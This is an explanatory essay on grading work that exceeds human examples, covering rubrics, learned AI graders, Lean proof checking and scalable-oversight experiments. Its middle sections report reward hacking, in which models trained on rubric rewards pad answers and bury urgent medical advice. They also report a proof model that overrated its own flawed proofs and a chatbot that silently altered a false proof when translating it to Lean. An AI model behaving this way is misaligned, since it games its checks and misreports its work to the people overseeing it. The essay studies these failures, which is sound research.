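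Sometimes that reason is what Sadler calls an emergent criterion, a merit missing from the list. He cites M. S. Marshall, who in 1968 recommended letting a work's distinctive features "rise to the surface of their own accord", because any prepared list would leave out some that matter only occasionally. Other criteria can't go on a list because markers recognise them from experience but can't put them into words.

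A marker can have all the right criteria and still miss how they work together. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and the two qualities in any pair may be worth more together than separately. A marker who adds up six scores ignores these interactions. In the chess puzzle, for example, the queen sacrifice is good only after the bishop's detour.

Sadler proposes a strict test for lists of criteria. A list passes if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. He accepts that lists for some technical work can pass. If a program needs only to be correct, efficient and robust, those three criteria fully describe its quality. He thinks no list short enough to use could do the same for an essay.

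The main reply is that students plan their work around the published criteria, so a marker who later rewards something else is unfair to those who could have provided it. *Addressing the Cons of Using Rubrics in Assessment*, from The Teaching Professor, notes that supporters of rubrics also value consistency between students and between instructors. An emergent criterion may also be a prejudice. Sadler himself lists ways overall impressions go wrong, such as favouring a hard-working student or marking an average essay down because it follows several excellent ones.

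Panadero and Jonsson (2020) add in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* that several critics rely on anecdotes and personal experience. Sadler's observations come largely from conversations with colleagues. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, the review found little empirical support for any of five major criticisms, including the limitations of criteria. The remaining criticisms largely disappeared when teachers used rubrics to help students improve, but that offers little reassurance when the purpose is to award a mark.

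Sadler's argument holds if even one excellent work has a merit outside the list, so the lack of studies doesn't refute it. But without studies, we don't know how often such works occur. If they are rare, a school may reasonably accept a few unfair marks in return for consistency.

A compromise is to make the hidden criteria public. *The complexity of grading student work* (2023) argues that markers need to identify and share their tacit criteria so that grades vary less. A marker who discovers a new criterion could add it to the list and mark every piece again, which a program could do easily, though a teacher would find it tedious. Marking again treats all finished work alike, but it doesn't help students who would have aimed for the new criterion had they known about it. Someone also still has to notice the criterion first.

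Experiments with AI judges provide some of the evidence missing from the education debate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the best of several answers, with or without a rubric that a model had written after seeing only the question. One small model chose correctly 57.0 percent of the time without a rubric and 50.6 percent with its own. The researchers had another model classify a sample of the failures, of which 34.2 percent involved missing criteria and another 24.1 percent involved criteria that were misaligned or too rigid. As Sadler would predict, the rubrics often missed whatever distinguished the actual answers. But a stronger model did slightly better with its own rubric (68.7 percent) than without one (68.3 percent), and the paper's criticism does not extend to carefully written human rubrics.

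### Criteria that their authors could not meet

Despite these problems, graders can use a rubric to recognise work that none of its authors could have produced, for example when several authors pool what they know. Suppose three doctors each list eight important points about a patient, four that all three list and four that the other two miss. Their combined rubric has 4 + 12 = 16 criteria, so an answer that meets them all contains twice as many important points as any one doctor's answer. It will get the highest score, even though no doctor supplied such an answer as an exemplar. The rubric's scores still have a ceiling, because a seventeenth point that none of the doctors thought of adds nothing to the score.

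HealthBench, a test of AI models' medical advice, applies this principle on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each, covering qualities such as accuracy, safety and communication. Because a language model can check an answer against each criterion, similar rubrics can also be used as rewards in training, which tests them much more severely.

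### Training against a rubric

The second half of Sadler's test is whether anyone can produce a work that meets all the criteria but isn't good. Training a model to raise its rubric score is in effect a search for such works, so rubrics are as open to over-optimisation as other learned graders.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways this can happen. In the first, the program that checks the criteria makes mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer meets only half of a two-part requirement. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with a weak checker and compared the checker's verdicts with those of three leading AI models. Early in training, all three rejected 39 percent of the criteria the checker had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With a stronger checker, the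 figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

In the second case, the checker correctly applies a rubric that leaves something out. Three judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger checker to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, training had improved the completeness of the answers by 1.07 points but lowered their accuracy by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

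The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including certain content. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind to 42.5 percent, and from 51.6 percent of the second kind to 49.6. With these weights, the rise adds about 13 points to the total score and the fall subtracts less than 0.2. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, but criteria that reward including content still make up 76.1 percent of their weight.

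Sadler worried about omissions that deny credit to unexpected merits. The omissions here let unexpected faults go unpunished, because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, since they did not retrain the model with different weights.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Before any training, its researchers edited a model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training on such rewards, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'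 criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

Giving credit for related criteria only when an answer met all of them, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A fuller method also cancelled the credit for a whole group of criteria if the answer made a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the physicians' criteria by 10.8 points, but the untrained model still did much better. Adding up criteria separately is therefore part of the problem, but missing criteria probably matter too.

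This study also asked two AI judges to compare answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0% | 1.4% |

The medical result matches that of Mahmoud and colleagues, but rubric training does not always make answers worse. Both judges strongly preferred the trained model's writing. In science, they disagreed almost completely, so at least one of them judged quality poorly. A judge without a rubric can reward an emergent criterion, but it can also follow its own preferences, and these comparisons alone can't show which it did.

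Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a remedy for padding. Their reward combines two numbers, the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets (recall) and the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary (precision):

reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the reward weighted both equally, a judge without a rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one 68.0 percent of the time on one set of medical questions, compared with 10.6 percent under the ordinary rubric reward. Answers were also much shorter.

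But a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a listed criterion. Suppose an answer meets 80 percent of the criteria, and eight of its ten sentences are correct and necessary, so its reward is 0.80. The writer then adds two correct sentences about a danger missing from the rubric. Precision falls to 8/12 and the reward to 0.73, just as it would for two sentences of padding. An ordinary rubric would have ignored the addition instead of penalising it. The remedy is sensible when most unlisted content is padding, but it makes the grader worse at the hardest task, which is recognising merits that the rubric doesn't list.

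### Telling a new merit from a new error

A grader that relies on the examples has no basis for telling a new merit from a new error, because neither appears in them. Scores for originality don't help, because bad ideas can be rare too. Expert judgement helps, but when most novelties are mistakes, an expert can still approve more bad ones than good ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar moves are good, and that an expert judges good and bad ones correctly 90 percent of the time. The expert approves 18 of the good moves and 98 of the 980 bad ones, so only about 16 percent of the approved moves are good.

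The source of the work can change these odds. If half of a player's unfamiliar moves are good, 90 percent of the ones the same expert approves will be good. AlphaGo's strength was therefore a reason to take move 37 seriously before anyone understood it. But a good record doesn't guarantee that each new move is good. AlphaGo made strange moves after Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, and some of those were mistakes. A record consists of earlier results, so it is indirect evidence from consequences.

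Judging work by its consequences is the most general test, but it requires agreement on what counts as a good result. In Go the good result is a win, and someone can test the program that resumes after a power cut by pulling the plug. An essay has no comparable test, and Sadler says that teachers' judgements of such work have no independent check. Even readers who know everything about the effects of an unusual structure may disagree about whether it is a merit. Their dispute is then about what to value, and more evidence about the essay may not settle it.

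Proof is more certain but less often available. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, assuming best play by both sides. A strange move in one of those positions can therefore be marked right or wrong without relying on anyone's opinion.

An explanation can also persuade an expert to recognise a new merit. In the chess study, the grandmaster who had made the natural bishop move acknowledged that the detour was clever after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. These were good evidence because a strong player can check each step and see that the sacrifice fails if the pawn stays where it is. An explanation that nobody can check might be just as persuasive and still be wrong. An explanation distinguishes merit from error only to the extent that it leads the listener to consequences or a proof.

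Weaker evidence, such as a good record, familiar parts or the approval of several independent judges, can still justify a closer look at a work. A grader could then report that it is unsure and send the work for testing instead of giving it a low mark. AlphaGo's search similarly tried a move that people would almost never play and used the results to determine whether to explore it further.

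## Grading AI reasoning that goes beyond human work

AlphaGo's developers could test a strange move only by playing more games. Mathematicians can test a strange proof more strictly by checking whether each step follows from earlier ones. Computers can now check many proofs this way without needing examples of good proofs. This makes mathematics especially well suited to studying how learned graders evaluate work beyond human examples, because researchers can compare the graders' scores with proof-checking results, which are more reliable than opinion.

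AI developers have usually trained models in mathematics by checking only the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that many problems require a proof and have no final answer to check. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 gave the right short answer to 73.1 percent of one set of olympiad-style problems, but earned only 18.6 percent of the marks on a set that required proofs. The proof set was harder, which explains part of the gap.

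### Training a grader on marked proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had one of its language models write proofs for them. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. People supplied only the marks and the marking guidelines. The model tended to write short proofs full of mistakes.

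DeepSeek then trained a second model as the grader. It reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution, lists the faults it finds and gives a mark. Its reward is

reward = 1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|

so giving a 1 to a proof that the expert marked 0.5 earns half the reward.

Under this rule, a grader that gives a proof 0 earns the full reward if the expert also gave it 0, even if the fault it lists doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the grader's lists of faults as well, and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each fault is real and whether the faults justify the mark. In further training, DeepSeek multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct mark with an invented fault earned little. The meta-verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as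 accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so part of the rise may come from its mistakes.

DeepSeek then used the grader's marks as the reward for a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proofs, this model tended to rate them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made 24 percent of the reward depend on accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof can receive a reward of 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, but receives nothing if the model rates it as perfect.

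### From expert marks to automatic ones

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. Shao and colleagues noticed that checking an objection is easier than thinking of one. For example, a reader who missed that step 4 divides by a number that might be zero can confirm it once someone points it out.

To replace expert marking, the grader analyses each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the majority verdict decides whether the report is valid. If enough valid reports support the lowest mark that any analysis gave, the proof gets that mark. If no report is valid, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic marks replaced expert marks entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

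Repeating the analysis helps when the grader notices an error only some of the time. If one analysis catches an error 20 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, 16 analyses all miss it about 3 percent of the time, and 64 almost never do. But an error that the grader never notices will survive any number of analyses, because copies of the same judge share the error. The flawed proof then gets a score of 1, and the next grader learns from it that the faulty step is acceptable.

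For the hardest problems, the finished system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping once a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the proofs it finally selected. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam exam, the leading mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

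The total score was higher than any contestant's, but the individual proofs may not have been beyond what a contestant could write. Putnam problems have known solutions, and contestants have six hours, which isn't enough time to write thousands of drafts. The experts' marks are more interesting as a test of the grader. Each round produced 512 new proofs, so the system could search more than 8,000 for one that the grader would accept. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, searching that hard for a high score tended to expose a small grader's errors. Here, nearly all the selected proofs were correct, though they covered only a few problems.

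A grader trained on mediocre proofs could grade a brilliant one because the standard for a valid step is the same in both. The steps in a brilliant proof are better chosen, but the grader doesn't have to know how anyone found them, only to follow each one. This stops working when the steps are too difficult for the grader to follow, or when the grade is supposed to reflect something besides validity.

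### How closely proof graders match experts

Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test for proof graders, IMO-GradingBench, from 1,000 AI-written solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems. Experts had marked each solution from 0 to 7. The graders saw only the problem and the solution, and classified the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, classifying 54.0 percent of solutions correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Gemini Deep Think came closest to the experts' marks, with an average error of 18.4 percent of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

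These models were from 2025, and today's are far stronger. Even then, INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that published a large collection of expert-marked AI proofs, found that models were approaching human experts at judging whether a proof is correct. This is easier than choosing among four categories, because a grader that confuses "incorrect" with "partly correct" still rejects the proof.

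Luong and colleagues also built a grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. They compared its average marks for 14 AI models with the experts' averages. The correlation was 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87. But averaging cancels much of the random error in individual marks. If each mark is typically off by 2 points, the average of 30 marks is off by only about 0.4. The grader sometimes missed broad logical errors and was sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. The correlation can stay high despite this harshness if such solutions are rare.

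A grader can be more accurate overall but worse at recognising the best work. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote a proof grader's code. The new grader was about 4 percentage points more accurate overall than Google DeepMind's, mainly because it handled the middle categories better. It graded almost-correct proofs as fully correct 70 times, compared with 98 for DeepMind's grader. But it correctly graded about 86 percent of the fully correct proofs, while DeepMind's correctly graded about 92 percent.

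Agreement rates can also mislead when most proofs deserve to fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) asks judges only whether a proof deserves a pass, which is at least 6 out of 7. In its sample of 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5 percent of the time. A judge with 90 percent agreement could still have rejected a third of the proofs that deserved to pass. The paper therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is zero for a judge that fails every proof.

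Graders trained or tested on ordinary proofs may also do worse on proofs by a system heavily optimized to get high marks from them. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) warns that Google DeepMind's grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It proposes treating any gap between the grader's marks and experts' marks as a possible sign that a model has exploited the grader. When olympiad medallists and mathematicians marked the paper's AI-written proofs without seeing the grader's scores, their marks were highly consistent with the grader's.

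Experts often disagree when they grade research-level proofs. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 research-level questions. On a scale of progress from 0 to 3, two graders gave the same mark 56.2 percent of the time and were within a point of each other 89.6 percent of the time. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7 percent of cases, but on whether the answer showed mathematical insight in only 68.9 percent. *IMProofBench* predicts that its regular graders will do better, because each specialises in the subject of the question. Still, a program trained on such marks would have a much firmer basis for judging correctness than insight.

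### When the grader already knows the solution

Privileged information is anything useful that the grader has and the writer of the work lacks, such as a known solution or notes on common mistakes. It allows a weaker grader to mark a stronger solver's work. A student who couldn't solve an olympiad problem can often follow the official solution and then see where another attempt goes wrong. Luong and colleagues give two reasons why their grader did so much better than models did on IMO-GradingBench. It had reference solutions, and its results were averaged over many problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reference solutions helped.

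A known solution helps a grader most when the new proof takes the same approach. It can also help with a different approach, because it shows which difficulties any proof has to overcome. If the known solution treats the number 1 as a special case, the grader can look for where the new proof deals with it. As in machine translation, though, the grader may treat the known solution as the standard and mark down a proof for leaving out steps it didn't need.

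Graders can still have privileged information for some research problems. First Proof, a challenge held in early 2026, consisted of ten research problems that their authors had solved. At least a couple of these had been open for years before that. Even so, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. When a model solves a problem that nobody else has solved, nobody can give the grader a solution or write detailed marking guidelines.

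Some new results are easy to check anyway. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, two mathematicians found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that this refutes Euler's conjecture, without knowing how it was found. But most results are claims about infinitely many cases, which can't be checked one by one. They need a proof, and a person or a machine has to check it.

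### Judging 722 manuscripts on open problems

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Counterexamples like the one to Euler's conjecture made up 21 percent.

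No human solutions existed to grade against, so OpenAI relied on other checks. About 42 percent of the main results (roughly 156) came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The other 216 had no complete Lean proof at the time of release.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

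Three out of 722 is less than half a percent, but that includes only the errors people found within a day. The success of the Lean-checked results also doesn't show how many of the others are right. A flawed argument can't pass the checker until someone repairs it, so the remaining errors are likely to be concentrated among the results without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some of the unchecked ones to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

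Human experts could examine only a small part of the collection at first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group did not endorse the results.

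Poor writing made judging harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. An essay-scoring engine such as e-rater gives too much credit to weak arguments in polished prose, while a busy mathematician may make the opposite mistake and reject a correct proof because it looks like the work of a crank.

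A later result settled whether one manuscript's theorem was true. The manuscript stated that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. Six weeks later, a researcher at Anthropic used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which implies a stronger limit of 1/2. The manuscript's theorem is therefore true even if its argument has a gap.

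### What a proof checker certifies

A mathematician who uses Lean writes definitions, a theorem and a proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically from the axioms and definitions. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a solution to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result. The kernel was not trained on examples of good proofs, so it does not penalize a proof for being unlike them.

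The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on machine checking. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who found it with the help of the company's model Claude, announced it in November 2026 as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could have read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day. The checker's kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

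Lean certifies only the theorem that someone has written in code, which may not be the intended one. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose a programmer writes the condition as "differ by at most 2" and forgets to require that the two primes be different. Every prime then forms a pair with itself, so Lean would accept an easy proof that leaves the conjecture open. A person who understands the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Four days after OpenAI released its manuscripts, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

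A dispute over Yang–Mills theory shows that choosing the right statement can be difficult. The theory underlies much of particle physics, and there is a million-dollar prize for proving that it exists as a mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence, which it described as part of the prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In his blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the announcement was misleading. He says the model proved only "weak existence", which means showing that some limiting theory exists without establishing its important properties. The official description of the problem rules out weak existence. Lean can't settle the dispute, which is about the theorem's worth rather than its truth.

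The written proof can also be wrong when the Lean proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The incorrect version gives −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A teacher who treated Lean's acceptance as a check on the original proof would have given full marks to a wrong answer.

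The same thing can happen in research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two use different arguments in places. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. The theorem stands, but readers can't rely on Lean for every intermediate claim in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

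Finally, Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. It accepts a short proof that explains why a theorem is true, but also an unreadable one of 17 million lines or a proof of something trivial. Judging such differences still requires people who know the field. Scientific American reports that mathematicians examined an earlier result by OpenAI's Astra model and found it less novel than it had seemed, because the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A mathematician who co-wrote the 2019 paper still called it "creative and at the same time elementary." Journals have begun to make such judgements too. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the startup Axiom pairs its Lean proofs with versions written for human readers.

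### Fields where results can replace examples

Other fields also have checks that need no exemplar, though Yang and colleagues point out that these may still depend on rules, references or environments that people created. The table compares what people must still judge when they use different checks.

| Work | Check that needs no exemplar | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Lean accepts it | Whether the theorem is the intended one and matters |
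| Program | It passes tests and runs fast | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| New drug | Laboratory tests, then trials on patients | Whether the benefits justify the side effects |
| Philosophical essay | None for its overall quality | Nearly everything |

Programs come closest to proofs, because a computer can run them and check the results. But tests, like formal theorems, can leave out part of what their author meant. If a test of a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

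A laboratory can measure whether a new molecule attaches to a protein even if the molecule looks nothing like any known drug. But a model in training needs many thousands of grades, which a laboratory can't supply quickly, and a trial on patients may take years. Researchers can train a grader to predict the laboratory's results quickly, but it will have to extrapolate when a molecule is unlike any that the laboratory has tested. They can use real results to correct the grader as long as they keep sending some of the unusual molecules to the laboratory.

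In philosophy, history or literature, the available outcomes are mostly further opinions. An essay may win a prize or influence later writers, but both depend on what readers think of it. A grader trained to predict an essay's later influence might do better than one trained on first impressions, because readers have had time to change their minds. It would still learn any mistakes readers never corrected.

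### How much of the credit belongs to learned graders

Learned graders have helped much more to find new proofs than to establish that they are correct. DeepSeek's grader supplied most of the writer's reward and chose which drafts to revise, so the Putnam result would hardly have been possible without it. But people believe the result because experts marked the final proofs. It is harder to say how much a learned grader contributed to OpenAI's manuscripts, because the company has not even named the model. Lean is the main reason to trust the 42 percent of results that it has checked. The reasons to trust the others are the model's record and whatever experts have managed to read.

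The two kinds of check also work together. When a learned grader objects that a step divides by zero, a person or a simpler program can check whether it does, regardless of the examples the grader learned from. A grader that gives reasons can therefore help to judge work when its marks alone would not be enough. An essay grader can give reasons too, but "the argument lacks depth" is much harder to confirm than a division by zero.

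Neither Lean nor DeepSeek's grader measures how important a result is. For the best-known problems, mathematicians had already judged that. They had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before Claude helped to find one, so nobody had to recognise the value of an unfamiliar idea. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its problems itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. If no one has asked a question before, a grader would have to predict whether mathematicians will come to find it interesting, and it could learn that only from questions that have interested them so far.

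## How to test a grader beyond the range of its examples

Developers usually test a grader by comparing its marks with experts' marks on work it has not seen. Goldfarb and colleagues tested their judge of news answers this way. Such a test can show that a grader is ready to replace an expert on ordinary work, but it reveals little about exceptional work, because test sets contain so little of it. If 10 of 1,000 test essays are outstanding, a grader that marks all 10 far too low but gets the other 990 right still agrees with the experts 99 percent of the time.

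Planting answers of known quality doesn't show how a grader handles answers better than its examples. In *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of an offline first-aid assistant, researchers mixed 45 planted answers with 287 real ones. Some planted answers were copies of the reference answer, some were fluent but unhelpful, and some broke a safety rule. All four AI judges scored every planted answer within the expected range. The judges can evidently recognise bad advice, but the best planted answer was the reference itself, so the test didn't show how they would score a better one.

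### Withholding the best work

A developer can simulate work beyond the range of the examples by training the grader on the weaker part of the available work and testing it on the better part, for which the correct marks are known. With the five programs, the developer would train the grader on A, B and C, which take 60 to 100 seconds, and test it on D and E.

| Rule fitted to A, B and C | Mark for D (correct: 4.5) | Mark for E (correct: 5) |
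|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.5 | 5 |
| Fixed number of marks for each halving of the time | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 4 |

The test shows the decision tree's ceiling and supports the straight line over the halving rule. But D and E both keep the safety check, so the test doesn't show how the grader would treat the shortcut program. The trend could also change below 40 seconds.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using 12,500 competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained graders only on levels 1 to 3. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score from the grader. This weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. The graders helped less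 when the researchers used them to train a model. With a grader's scores as part of the reward, a small model improved from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on the easy problems but only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent on the hard ones.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports success across a larger gap in difficulty between training and test problems. Its grader, which wrote out its reasoning and had trained only on grade-school mathematics, beat majority voting on high-school competition problems.

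A later study, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), suggests that graders trained only on easier problems still miss much of the possible gain on hard ones. On 184 hard geometry problems, a majority vote among 16 attempts gave the right answer 42.9 percent of the time. Graders that had trained on easy, medium and hard problems raised this to 53.4 percent. A grader trained on only easy and medium problems raised it to 46.2 percent, less than a third of that gain.

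The graders found correct answers especially hard to identify when they were rare. On another 441 problems, most of which an automated solver had failed to solve, when only one of the 16 attempts was correct, the graders gave it the highest score about 15 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random choice. This matters for outstanding work because it is also likely to be alone among many ordinary attempts.

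Researchers disagree about how far learning from easy problems carries over to hard ones, at least for models that solve problems rather than grade them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data gave 70 to 100 percent of the benefit of training on hard data, but that this share may fall when the gap in difficulty is large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easier problems did not consistently improve models' performance on harder ones. A developer can check for a decline by training a grader on level 1 and testing it separately on each of levels 2 to 5. If its accuracy falls at every step, the developer has little reason to trust it beyond level 5.

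The main weakness of withholding is that people could produce and mark all the withheld work. A correct solution to a hard problem is also not necessarily better than a correct solution to an easy one, so these studies test whether a grader can follow harder reasoning more than whether it recognises higher quality. They may not even test that, because they count a choice as right if the final answer is right. Yue and Qu used GPT-5.4 to check the reasoning behind 195 correct answers, and only 12 of the derivations passed. A language model may also have been trained on the withheld problems and their solutions before it was trained to grade.

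### Letting less expert people supervise

Sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The model's ability has to lie between that of the supervisors and a group of experts. The supervisors work without help from the experts, who check the results at the end. This puts the supervisors in the position everyone would be in with work beyond human ability, except that the experts can tell them how well they did.

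Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version of this test with exam questions from many academic subjects. People working alone answered 57 percent correctly, and the model answered 66 percent correctly in its best setting. People who could question the model in a chat answered 75 percent correctly, well below the estimated 90 percent for experts. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in the situation the test is meant to imitate.

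People can beat a model this way without being able to judge its answers. Suppose someone knows the answer to 30 percent of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 60 percent of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person scores 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5 percent. By answering the familiar questions and copying the model on the others, the person scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 percent. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

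Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data from 2022 and concluded that this strategy probably explained part of the gain. They then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew much about these subjects. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to it and 71 percent afterwards, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both options made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

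A university could test an essay grader in the same way by training it on marks from first-year students and comparing its marks with those of experienced examiners. The design also works for tasks without answer keys. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough software expertise guide a model as it writes a plan for a program, and an expert evaluates the plan. But sandwiching always needs someone more capable to check the result. If a grader trained on students' marks learns to mark like an examiner, the test shows that it can avoid repeating the students' mistakes. Those may be quite different from the mistakes examiners make when they grade work better than their own.

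### Correcting many cheap marks with a few expert ones

Experts may be able to mark a small part of the new work, even if marking all of it would take too long. A cheap grader can then mark the rest, and the experts' marks show how far its average is off. Suppose the grader passes 80 percent of 10,000 answers by a new AI system. Experts mark another 500 answers, chosen at random, and pass 74 percent of them, while the grader passes 82 percent of the same 500. The grader is 8 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 72 percent:

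corrected score = grader's average on the large sample + (experts' average − grader's average) on the small sample

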